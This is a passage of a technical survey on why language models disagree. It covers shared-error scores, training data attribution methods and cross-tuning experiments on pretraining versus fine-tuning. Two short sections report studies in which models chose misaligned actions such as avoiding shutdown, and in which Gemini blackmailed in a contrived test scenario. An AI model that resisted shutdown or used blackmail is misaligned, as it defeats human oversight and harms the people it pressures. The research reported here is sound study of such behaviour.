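Tieman and Markou went further in correcting for tempting answers. They gave 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, questions from ten benchmarks and sampled each answer five times. Their score measures how often two models give the same wrong answer in cases where at least one of them is wrong. They set the chance level for each pair by using the other 36 models to estimate, for each question, how often two wrong answers match. If nearly every model that errs picks the same option, the chance level rises.

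After this correction, the average score was still about 0.14, where 0 is chance, so tempting wrong answers don't seem to account for all shared errors. However, the baseline still assumes that the two models' errors are independent across questions. If some questions are hard for every model, two models will fail together more often than the baseline predicts, and the score will be positive even without any particular link between them. This score and CAPA ranked pairs of models similarly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98 on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

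For numerical answers, researchers can correlate the sizes of the models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) did this for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Without the questions whose outcomes may have been in the training data, the average was 0.78. Part of any such correlation arises simply because both errors depend on the same outcome. If two forecasters each say about 50% and the event happens, both are off by about 50 percentage points, however they reached their numbers. Similarly, if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will appear to share a mistake.

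*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study of 15 small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. About 5.5% of the answers in the key looked suspect, but removing them made little difference. The models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to a few extreme quantities. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for AI judges from the same provider. Kim and colleagues found an effect of a shared developer, but it was small on HELM and not statistically significant in a third dataset, where 20 models rated resumes. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they will make different errors.

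### Free-form text

Most of these scores assume a short list of possible answers, which an essay or a conversation doesn't have. Goel and colleagues give a version of CAPA for short open answers such as numbers or names. It counts exact matches and sets the expected agreement to a₁a₂, because two independent models would almost never give the same wrong answer. For longer text, they say that finding a good similarity measure is still an open problem. One workaround is to have a judge model sort the texts into a few categories and then apply the scores above, though the judge's errors will affect the results.

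Another approach compares the texts directly. An *embedding model* turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two texts is then one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The average distance between two models ranged from 0.16 to 0.39. Repeated answers from a single model were 0.20 apart on average, so some pairs of models were closer together than a typical model's repeated answers.

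They also tried a measure that ignores meaning and asks how well one text helps a program compress another. With C(x) for the compressed length of text x, and xy for the two texts joined together, the *normalized compression distance* is

NCD = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance between them is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they had no patterns in common, the joint length would be about 900 bytes and the distance about 1. The distance depends on which characters the texts contain and how often, as well as on their order. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou scrambled the bytes of every answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the new distances did not predict.

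Pairs with a larger remaining distance tended to share fewer errors on the ten benchmarks, which contained none of the open-ended prompts. With accuracy and distance in meaning held fixed, the rank correlation between the two averaged −0.22 and was negative on every benchmark. With only accuracy held fixed, distance in meaning was almost uncorrelated with shared errors (−0.02). So two models can write answers that mean different things and still get the same benchmark questions wrong.

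The compression result is less secure than its consistency suggests. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs, and its size depends on how Tieman and Markou adjusted for accuracy. Without the control for meaning, the correlation was −0.14 when they adjusted by rank and −0.03 when they used a simple linear adjustment. It was positive before they removed the part that scrambled texts predict.

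## Can the disagreement be traced to training data?

If two models answer differently because they learned from different text, changing the text should change the answers. *Training data attribution* estimates how a model's answer to an input would change if certain examples had been missing from its training data. For the car wash question, a researcher could track the score s, the log-probability of "Walk" minus that of "Drive". If s falls when the model is trained without a set of texts about the benefits of walking, those texts contributed to its preference for "Walk".

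The direct test is to train a model twice, once with the examples and once without them. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) did this for a single 194-token passage, using pairs of pretraining runs that were bit-for-bit identical until one run received the passage. But each pair tests only one passage, and a language model learns from millions or billions of documents, so most attribution methods estimate the effect of removing examples without actually removing them.

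### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, estimated these effects by training a great many models on parts of the same dataset. A *datamodel* is a simple function that predicts a trained model's output on one fixed input from which training examples were included. It ignores what the examples contain. In the linear version, with n training examples,

predicted output = θ₀ + θ₁w₁ + … + θₙwₙ

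where w₁ is 1 if training included the first example and 0 if it did not, and so on. The weight θ₁ is then the predicted effect of including the first example.

To find the weights, a researcher draws random subsets of the training data, trains a new model on each, records every model's output on the chosen input, and regresses the outputs on the ones and zeros. The regression penalizes large weights so that most of them become zero, because a single answer probably depends on only a few examples. Training the models takes the most compute, but it has to be done only once because the same models can be run on any number of inputs.

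Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. They measured each classifier's output on a test image as the logit of the right class minus the highest wrong logit. For each test image, they then fit a linear model that predicts this output from which photos were in the training half, with one weight per photo. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and average actual outputs was above 0.99. They used the weights to choose which photos to remove to change a particular answer. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training photos, or 0.4% of the total, was enough to make the classifier wrong. So two models with almost the same training data can still disagree because of the small part that differs.

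Suppose someone uses one recipe to train models A and B on different parts of a common pool of examples. In the linear form, the weights of the shared examples cancel out, so the predicted difference between the models' outputs is the total weight of the examples used only for A minus the total weight of those used only for B. This prediction is for the average over seeds, because a datamodel describes what a recipe tends to produce rather than one particular model.

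Datamodels can also compare two training recipes, as long as both use the same training set, because the seventh weight refers to the seventh training example under both recipes. Activations don't line up like this, since the seventh number in one network's layer has no particular relation to the seventh in another's.

### Comparing two recipes with ModelDiff

*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) builds a comparison method on this property. The method first fits a datamodel for every test input under each recipe, then scales each datamodel to length 1. This keeps the relative importance of the training examples and discards the overall strength of their effect.

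The second step removes what the recipes have in common. For each test input, the method takes recipe A's datamodel and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as recipe B's:

residual = θ(A) − (θ(A) · θ(B)) θ(B)

Suppose there are three training examples, and the datamodels for some input are (0.8, 0.6, 0) for A and (1, 0, 0) for B. Their dot product is 0.8, so we subtract (0.8, 0, 0) from A's datamodel, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.6, 0). The second training example therefore matters only to A's models.

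Residuals are not always this easy to interpret. The residual in the other direction, from B to A, is (0.36, −0.48, 0), which has a large weight on the second example even though B's models don't depend on that example at all. A residual therefore needs checking against the original datamodels.

Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which the residuals of all the test inputs vary most. Each direction is a weighted combination of training examples and might emphasize photos with a certain background. As a check, a direction should account for much of the variation in A's datamodels and little of the variation in B's. Shah and colleagues prove that, if the datamodels are exact, the difference between these two amounts equals how much more sensitive A's outputs are than B's when training includes the direction's examples more or less often.

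The method then collects the test inputs whose residuals align best with a direction. A person looks at these inputs, guesses what feature they share, and adds it to other inputs. If the guess is right, the answers of A's models should change more than those of B's, or the reverse.

Shah and colleagues tried this on three choices that developers of image classifiers often face. The first was whether to use data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips training images. On Living17, a set of photos of 17 kinds of animals, one direction corresponded to photos of spiders on webs. Laying a web pattern over random images raised confidence in the label "spider" by 15% on average in models trained with augmentation, and by 1% in models trained without it. The second choice was whether to pretrain classifiers on the large photo collection ImageNet or train them from scratch, which they studied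 on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell land birds from water birds. The third was the learning rate and batch size, which control how large and noisy the training steps are, and which they studied on CIFAR-10.

| Recipe A | Recipe B | Added feature | Label | Change in confidence, A | Change in confidence, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | Without | Spider web | Spider | +15% | +1% |
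| With augmentation | Without | Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14% | +2% |
| Pretrained | From scratch | Yellow patch | Land bird | −4% | +12% |
| Pretrained | From scratch | Human face | Land bird | +4% | −1% |
| Large steps, small batches | Small steps, large batches | Black-and-white patch | Dog | +9% | +14% |
| Large steps, small batches | Small steps, large batches | Window-like rectangles | Truck | +2% | +7% |

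The direction matters more than the exact numbers, because the numbers depend on how large or opaque the added feature is. For the web, the paper also gives 11% and 13%.

Augmentation raised average accuracy on Living17 from 81% to 89%, so the more accurate recipe also relies more on webs. Photos of webs without spiders would be a good test for disagreements between the two recipes. Shah and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only test images on which the two recipes agree, and found similar directions. ModelDiff can thus show that two recipes reach the same answer by relying on different training examples, which can't be learned from comparing the answers alone.

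The final test changes the inputs, not the training data. It confirms that webs affect the answer, but the link to particular training photos still depends on the datamodels. To estimate these, Shah and colleagues trained 120,000 models per recipe for Living17 and 50,000 per recipe for each of the other two studies. They got similar datamodels with a tenth as many models, but even 5,000 training runs would be infeasible for a large language model.

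### Attribution without thousands of models

*Influence functions*, an older tool from statistics, avoid the retraining. They estimate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more:

influence of example i = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

Here ∇L(i) is the gradient of the example's loss, which shows how the example pulls on the model's weights. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, determines how far the trained weights would move in response. The gradient ∇f converts that movement into a change in the output f. The formula works well for simple models such as logistic regression. For neural networks, H is far too large to compute in full, and training rarely ends at the kind of minimum that the formula assumes.

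*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gets around this by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights. It compresses each example's gradient with a random projection and applies a known formula for logistic regression. It then averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the training data and sets small scores to zero. On CIFAR-10 and a text classification task, it could match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

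The usual test for such methods is the *linear datamodeling score*. Researchers remove random parts of the training data, retrain, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) came close to the maximum score of 1 by computing the influence function exactly, differentiating backward through every step of the training run. With a random 1% of the data removed, it scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

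These comparisons slightly favor MAGIC because it fixes the seed and predicts what one specific model would have done, while TRAK and similar methods are designed to predict the average over seeds. MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data is removed, and the Gemma result covers only the fine-tuning examples, not the far larger pretraining corpus. Still, predicting the behavior of one specific model is an advance for explaining disagreements, which are usually between two specific models.

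Tracing a model's output on one input to its training data this way takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. They send a weighted combination of many inputs through one backward pass and estimate the influences for each input from fewer passes than there are inputs. They tested this on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million weights.

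Other researchers use approximations that take less compute. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution in large language models, runs 3.2 times faster on average than the fastest earlier libraries. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly toward and away from its own output, then look for the training examples whose loss changes most.

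When two models are trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, no method can trace their disagreements to the training data, because both learned from the same data. Attribution can show how each model used that data, but it can't find a document that only one of them saw. Changing only the seed changed many individual answers in the PolyPythias models, so a good share of disagreements may have no explanation in the training data.

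### Whether the scores point to the right documents

Attribution methods often give different results, so two researchers could trace the same answer to different training documents simply because they chose different methods. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, applied twelve methods to language models with up to 8 billion weights. The methods used gradients, the model's activations, text embeddings or shared words. They tested how well one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task where chance accuracy is 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same kind of information. Between different kinds, it exceeded 65% only for embeddings and shared words.

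Retraining can show which tool is right, at least for small models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used it to check three influence methods on GPT-2-type models. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. Influential texts for the car wash answer might likewise not mention car washes, which would make them hard to recognize by reading. Such checks take a lot of computation even at this scale. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining to validate its attributions, or nearly eight months on one GPU.

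Removing the top-scoring documents can also have little effect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Coalson and colleagues tried to make a small language model less toxic. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead scored individual tokens and suppressed the high-scoring ones during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

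Repetition causes a different problem. Suppose ten documents state the same fact and any one of them is enough to teach it. Removing one changes nothing, so its measured influence is zero, although removing all ten would change the answer. Training models on random halves of the data helps only slightly, because only about one in a thousand halves lacks all ten documents. A linear datamodel would give each document a weight of 1/512 of the full effect, so it would predict only about 2% of the effect of removing all ten. Facts and attitudes that are common on the web are probably repeated far more than ten times, so many disagreements may have no short list of responsible documents.

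Matlin and colleagues add that removing a document, giving it more weight, and replacing part of the data mix are different changes, and that an estimate of one change's effect does not carry over to the others. An influence score estimates the effect of a tiny change in a document's weight. It supports a claim about removal only if someone has checked that the scores correlate with the effects of removal, as Ilyas and Engstrom did.

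### Models with different or secret training data

Models from two companies have different training sets, so their datamodel weights can't be matched and ModelDiff does not apply. If both datasets are available, a researcher can pool them and train small models on different mixtures. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) give some reason to trust small models as stand-ins for large ones. They trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters varied across datasets much like those of models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computation to train. With even smaller models, the match was poor on two of six test sets, both for question answering. The match was also less reliable for individual questions than for averages, which is a drawback for explaining a single disagreement.

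Khaddaj and colleagues also computed attribution scores from image classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller than the one they wanted to explain. The linear datamodeling score barely dropped, from 0.21 to 0.19. But 0.21 is already low, so the attribution scores were weak predictors even without the smaller models.

Developers often keep training data secret. OpenAI has published the weights of GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B but not their training data, so outsiders cannot compute an influence score for any document behind "Walk" or "Drive". They can still look for signs that a model trained on a particular text. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions research on extracting training data from models and on detecting benchmark questions in their training data. If one model can recite a document and another can't, the first probably saw it more often,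 but this doesn't show that the document affected the disputed answer.

Researchers can also estimate which inputs are sensitive to the choice of training text without seeing that text. In *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction*, Krishna (2026) trained small language models on separate samples from the same source, such as news articles. Krishna then used a third sample to measure how much the counts of neighboring words vary between documents, and forecast from this where the models would disagree most. The forecasts partly identified those inputs but did not predict how quickly the disagreement shrank as the samples grew. This is a modest success in a favorable setting, since two companies' training sets differ in much more than which articles they sampled.

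A description of how two models disagree can suggest what to look for in their training data. *VERBA* (2025) uses a language model to describe the differences between two models' predictions, and one of its tests used two models of the same type with different training sets. The descriptions cover what the models do but don't identify why they differ.

If a model's weights are open, a researcher can test a suspected cause by adding data instead of removing it. If training GPT-OSS-120B further on texts that recommend walking moves its answer toward "Walk", such texts can produce the preference. They may not have influenced the smaller model's answer, however, and Matlin and colleagues point out that the same data can have a different effect at another stage of training. When two models share a base model and the developers have released the fine-tuning data, researchers can also swap the entire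 fine-tuning datasets.

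## Does it come from pretraining, post-training or the training objective?

A researcher can learn which part of training causes a disagreement, without knowing which documents are responsible, by swapping entire fine-tuning datasets between two models. In this kind of *factorial experiment*, the researcher picks two or more factors in training, such as the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, and trains a model on every combination while keeping everything else the same. If the behavior changes consistently with one factor, that factor is a cause.

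### Two base models and two datasets

Suppose one company fine-tunes base model A on dataset 1, and the resulting model, A1, answers "Walk" to the car wash question 80% of the time. Another company fine-tunes base model B on dataset 2, and its model, B2, answers "Walk" 20% of the time. The base models and the datasets both differ, so either could explain the difference in answers. To find out, someone has to train A on dataset 2 (A2) and B on dataset 1 (B1).

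If A2 answers "Walk" 80% of the time and B1 20%, the answer depends on the base model. If the rates are reversed, it depends on the dataset. If both rates are 50%, the base model and the dataset each account for half of the gap. If both are 20%, only the combination of base model A and dataset 1 produces the preference for walking, an effect statisticians call an *interaction*. Each combination needs several seeds to rule out chance.

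The average effects of the two ingredients are

effect of base model = ½[(A1 + A2) − (B1 + B2)]

effect of dataset = ½[(A1 + B1) − (A2 + B2)]

and they always add up to A1 − B2, the original disagreement. But averages can hide an interaction. Both effects are 30 points when A2 and B1 are at 50%, and also when they are at 20%, so it is necessary to look at all four models.

### Cognitive biases in OLMo and T5

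In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky call this kind of swap *cross-tuning*. They applied it to OLMo-7B and T5-11B, language models with about 7 and 11 billion weights. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5's developers had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on both datasets, with three random seeds per combination, which made twelve models.

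They scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, which are patterns of irrational judgment known from psychology. Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question, one of which contains a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In the test for anchoring, the model plays a manager who allocates resources, and one version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the model's answer shifts in the same direction as people's answers typically do.

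The clearest case is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether the logic is valid. These are the average scores on valid arguments:

| | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

All six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above it. By the formulas above, the base model accounts for nearly all of the 0.30 gap between OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. But this test isn't typical, because Itzhak and colleagues included it after seeing that the developers' own fine-tuned models had opposite scores. Scores for other biases were much noisier. For status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, OLMo on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 across its three seeds.

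To compare all the biases at once, they treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which way of grouping the points gives the tighter groups. Their main measure was the *silhouette score*. If a is a model's average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the other group, its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score is the average over all models. It is 1 for tight groups that are far apart and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. They computed it once with a single score per bias and once with separate scores for individual test scenarios. For comparison, they included random groups and groups found by k-means, an algorithm that had no information about how the models differed in training.

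| Grouping | OLMo and T5, by bias | OLMo and T5, by scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By fine-tuning dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By k-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

The base model matters more than the dataset, but a silhouette score of 0.1 is still low. On average, two models with the same base were only 11% closer together than two with different bases, and two with the same dataset were 4% closer than two with different datasets. The dataset's effect was also greater than chance in the scenario-level comparison, so Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion that biases are "mainly shaped by pretraining" means that pretraining was the stronger of two fairly weak influences.

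The study's fine-tuning method may have exaggerated the base model's influence. To save computation, the study used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only a correction to them, built from two narrow matrices. This limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. The study also used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The resulting models achieved at least 85% of the original fine-tuning's improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but they reproduced its biases less well. Across the biases, their average scores correlated with those of the developers' fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. For instance, the developers' fine-tuned T5 scored 0.86 on status-quo bias, while the study's versions averaged 0.19.

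The last column of the table partly addresses this objection with six models that other groups made by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 or Mistral on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. The ranking is the same, but there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the division by base model would rank first by chance one time in ten.

### Changing only the pretraining text

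OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data, so a behavior that follows the base model does not necessarily come from the data. Testing the effect of the data alone requires pretraining new models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differ only in their pretraining text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussions of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

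Each test question describes a situation and offers an AI assistant two actions, one of which is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers want (for example, avoiding shutdown). Before post-training, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, while the model whose pretraining text included documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. Both models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. Afterwards, with a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates were 34% and 9%, respectively. So a difference in pretraining text alone can make two models disagree even after identical post-training.

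The documents about badly behaved AI had a less lasting effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% before post-training, but afterwards the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. A disagreement between two base models can therefore reverse during post-training. However, the rise to 51% could be due to chance, because Tice and colleagues' error bars cover different prompt formats but not different pretraining seeds.

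### Stances on contested topics

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when a model's stances on contested topics change during post-training. They started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. At regular points in training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics (for example, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?") and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed, and they averaged these probabilities over each topic to get the model's stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

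Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The datasets' own answers on the test topics leaned the same way: 72% of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral, and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive.

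Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimization with two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three algorithms. *PPO* first trains a *reward model* to score answers, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. *DPO* and *SimPO* train the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

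They describe the resulting changes as minimal. This slightly understates them, at least for UltraFeedback. Most of the changes they list for it are 13 points or less, but on climate change PPO raised the supportive share by 20 points and SimPO by 27, more than Alpaca did on immigration.

They attribute the small changes to the datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ mostly in style, such as length or tone. To test this, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for a position and one against it, and marked the answers in favor as preferred. DPO then raised the smallest Llama model's supportive share on immigration by 53 points. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. So preference optimization can change a model's stance when the preferred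 and rejected answers differ in stance, but it may not fully reverse what supervised fine-tuning has set.

### Whether the two results conflict

Itzhak and colleagues attribute biases mainly to pretraining, while Bhatia and colleagues, in Value Drifts, attribute stances mainly to supervised fine-tuning. Both can be right, because Itzhak and colleagues used cross-tuning to measure the gap between models, and Value Drifts measures the change within each model. Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of neutral answers from 20% to 60% in one model and from 40% to 80% in another. Fine-tuning then explains the 40-point change within each model, but the 20-point gap between them comes entirely from the base models. Bhatia and colleagues leave the role of pretraining to future work.

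The two projects also studied different behaviors. Fine-tuning datasets contain many answers that take or avoid a stance, which a model can imitate directly. They probably contain few answers that display anchoring, so the base model has more influence on anchoring. This is only a guess, since neither project tested the behavior the other studied.

The result of a factorial experiment also depends on which versions of each ingredient the researcher picks. If the fine-tuning datasets are very small or nearly identical, the choice between them will have almost no effect, however important fine-tuning is in general. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, varied the amount of data. They built reward models from a Llama model and Google's Gemma with identical preference data and settings. When scoring one-word answers to a question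 about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. Most of this gap disappeared with about 100,000 preference pairs, but a third model, Qwen, still differed from the other two with that much data.

Christian and colleagues began with models that their developers had already post-trained, so a difference that traces back to the starting model might not come from pretraining. They therefore checked the pretrained versions, whose word probabilities showed the same difference. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues also started from post-trained models in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025). They trained all eight combinations of two models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets and two algorithms (PPO and DPO), then tested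 how the models balance honesty against kindness when, say, someone asks about a bad cake. Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did with every dataset and algorithm. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the choice of base model and its pretraining data, but it could equally come from Alibaba's and Meta's post-training.

Even within a single model, different behaviors can have different sources. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, splits the fine-tuning data into prompts and example answers. The researchers took the base version of Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from the dataset of Olmo 3, a newer OLMo model. They used either the answers that came with the prompts or new ones from other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They looked at three behaviors of Gemini:

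| Behavior | What happened with Olmo's prompts |
|---|---|
| Doubting that the year is really 2026 | Remained with Gemini's answers but not with the others |
| Blackmail in a contrived test scenario | Remained with Gemini's answers but not with the others |
| Expressing distress when repeatedly told it is wrong | Fell with every set of answers |

The blackmail and the doubts about the date thus depend mostly on the example answers, while the distress depends more on the prompts. The base model also seems to affect the distress, because Olmo expressed less of it than Gemini after fine-tuning on the same data.

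The experiment also shows why swapping answers can reveal causes that removing them does not. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date. When the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's, which gave the model examples of different behavior, the doubts about the date went away. When they only removed the prompts, almost nothing changed, perhaps because milder signs of the same behavior remained in the rest of Gemini's answers.

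### Same data, different algorithm

Training algorithms are hard to compare on exactly the same data because they use data differently. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) points out that PPO requires the language model to generate new answers during training, while DPO does not. A model trained with PPO therefore learns partly from its own text.

Bhatia and colleagues did use the same pairs for all three algorithms, and the results differed widely. On the pairs with supportive answers preferred, where DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15 and PPO by none. The loss functions suggest why. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimizes

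−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), where r(y) = log p(y) − log p₀(y)

p(y) is the probability the model gives the answer, p₀(y) is that probability before preference optimization began, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β is a setting the researcher chooses. SimPO replaces r(y) with log p(y) divided by the length of the answer, and subtracts a target margin γ inside σ. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that SimPO largely stops changing the model once the preferred answer leads by this margin, and that PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting point limits how much the model changes. When they weakened the penalty, PPO changed the stances more, so part of the apparent difference between algorithms comes from their settings.

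*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared more algorithms but measured accuracy instead of stances. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among models with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 38.7% for SimPO to 58.0% for a form of reinforcement learning. The five methods tested scored within 0.54 points of one another on a harder mathematics benchmark not used in training, and within 0.47 points on general benchmarks. Among models with 7 billion weights, SimPO had the highest accuracy on GSM8K, at 85.8%. In a separate test of 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each, none was significantly better than the original.

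The algorithm alone doesn't explain the 19-point range at the smaller size, because the training data also differed. Supervised fine-tuning used reference solutions, the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning used new answers generated during training. Only the preference methods shared the same data, and SimPO and DPO still differed by 10 points. Formatting also affects the scores, since GSM8K's strict scoring rejects correct answers in the wrong format. On the other benchmarks, models with nearly equal accuracy may still have given different answers, as the PolyPythias models with different seeds did.

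Changing the pretraining objective has larger effects. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models, ranging from 17 million to 1 billion weights, on the same data. In each pair, the *decoder* learned to predict the next token from the text before it, and the *encoder* learned to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Encoders were better at classifying and finding texts, while decoders were generally better at generating them. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 150 million weights scored 89.2% and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2%.

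The pairs also disagreed in ways unrelated to ability. When Weller and colleagues had the models choose a pronoun for a person described by occupation, encoders chose a gender-neutral one much more often than decoders. The researchers attribute this to the training objective, but it could also arise because only encoders can use the words after the pronoun. The researchers also tested the two differently, having encoders fill in a blank but comparing the probabilities of whole sentences for decoders.

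Weller and colleagues trained each finished model on another 50 billion tokens with the other objective, but decoders converted into encoders this way remained worse at classification than models that had been encoders from the start. By contrast, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) found that next-token prediction followed by filling in hidden tokens gave better encoders than filling in hidden tokens alone. Its models were trained on about 100 billion tokens, compared with up to 2 trillion in Seq vs Seq. Weller and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the conflict, since models learn from every token in next-token prediction, which helps when data is limited.

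### Why outsiders can't do this with closed models

Cross-tuning requires the weights of both models before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning datasets, and enough of the training recipe to repeat it. Companies that only sell access to a model usually keep all of these secret. Murthy and colleagues also studied models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for those models they could vary only the prompt and the amount of reasoning before the answer.

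Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) applied supervised fine-tuning, but none of the later training stages, to two Gemini models that had only been pretrained. On a range of safety tests, the results closely matched those of the finished models. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributes little to how these two models behave on such tests, although the researchers caution that other companies' models may be different. Nobody outside Google can repeat the experiment because the pretrained versions aren't public.

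Pretraining experiments also take a lot of compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs used about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which are common in AI training, even though the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Outsiders can collect a closed model's answers and fine-tune an open base model on them. If the open model picks up the behavior, then training on example answers can produce it, though the closed model may have acquired it in another way. Some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models, but this only adds a stage at the end of training, so it can't show how the model would have behaved without an earlier stage.

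## Can an ambiguous specification make models disagree?

Some developers base part of post-training on written guidelines for a model's behavior, called model specifications or constitutions. According to *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), only OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are official, public and up to date. If such a document leaves a case open, or its principles conflict, models trained on it could handle the case differently.

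### How a written principle affects training

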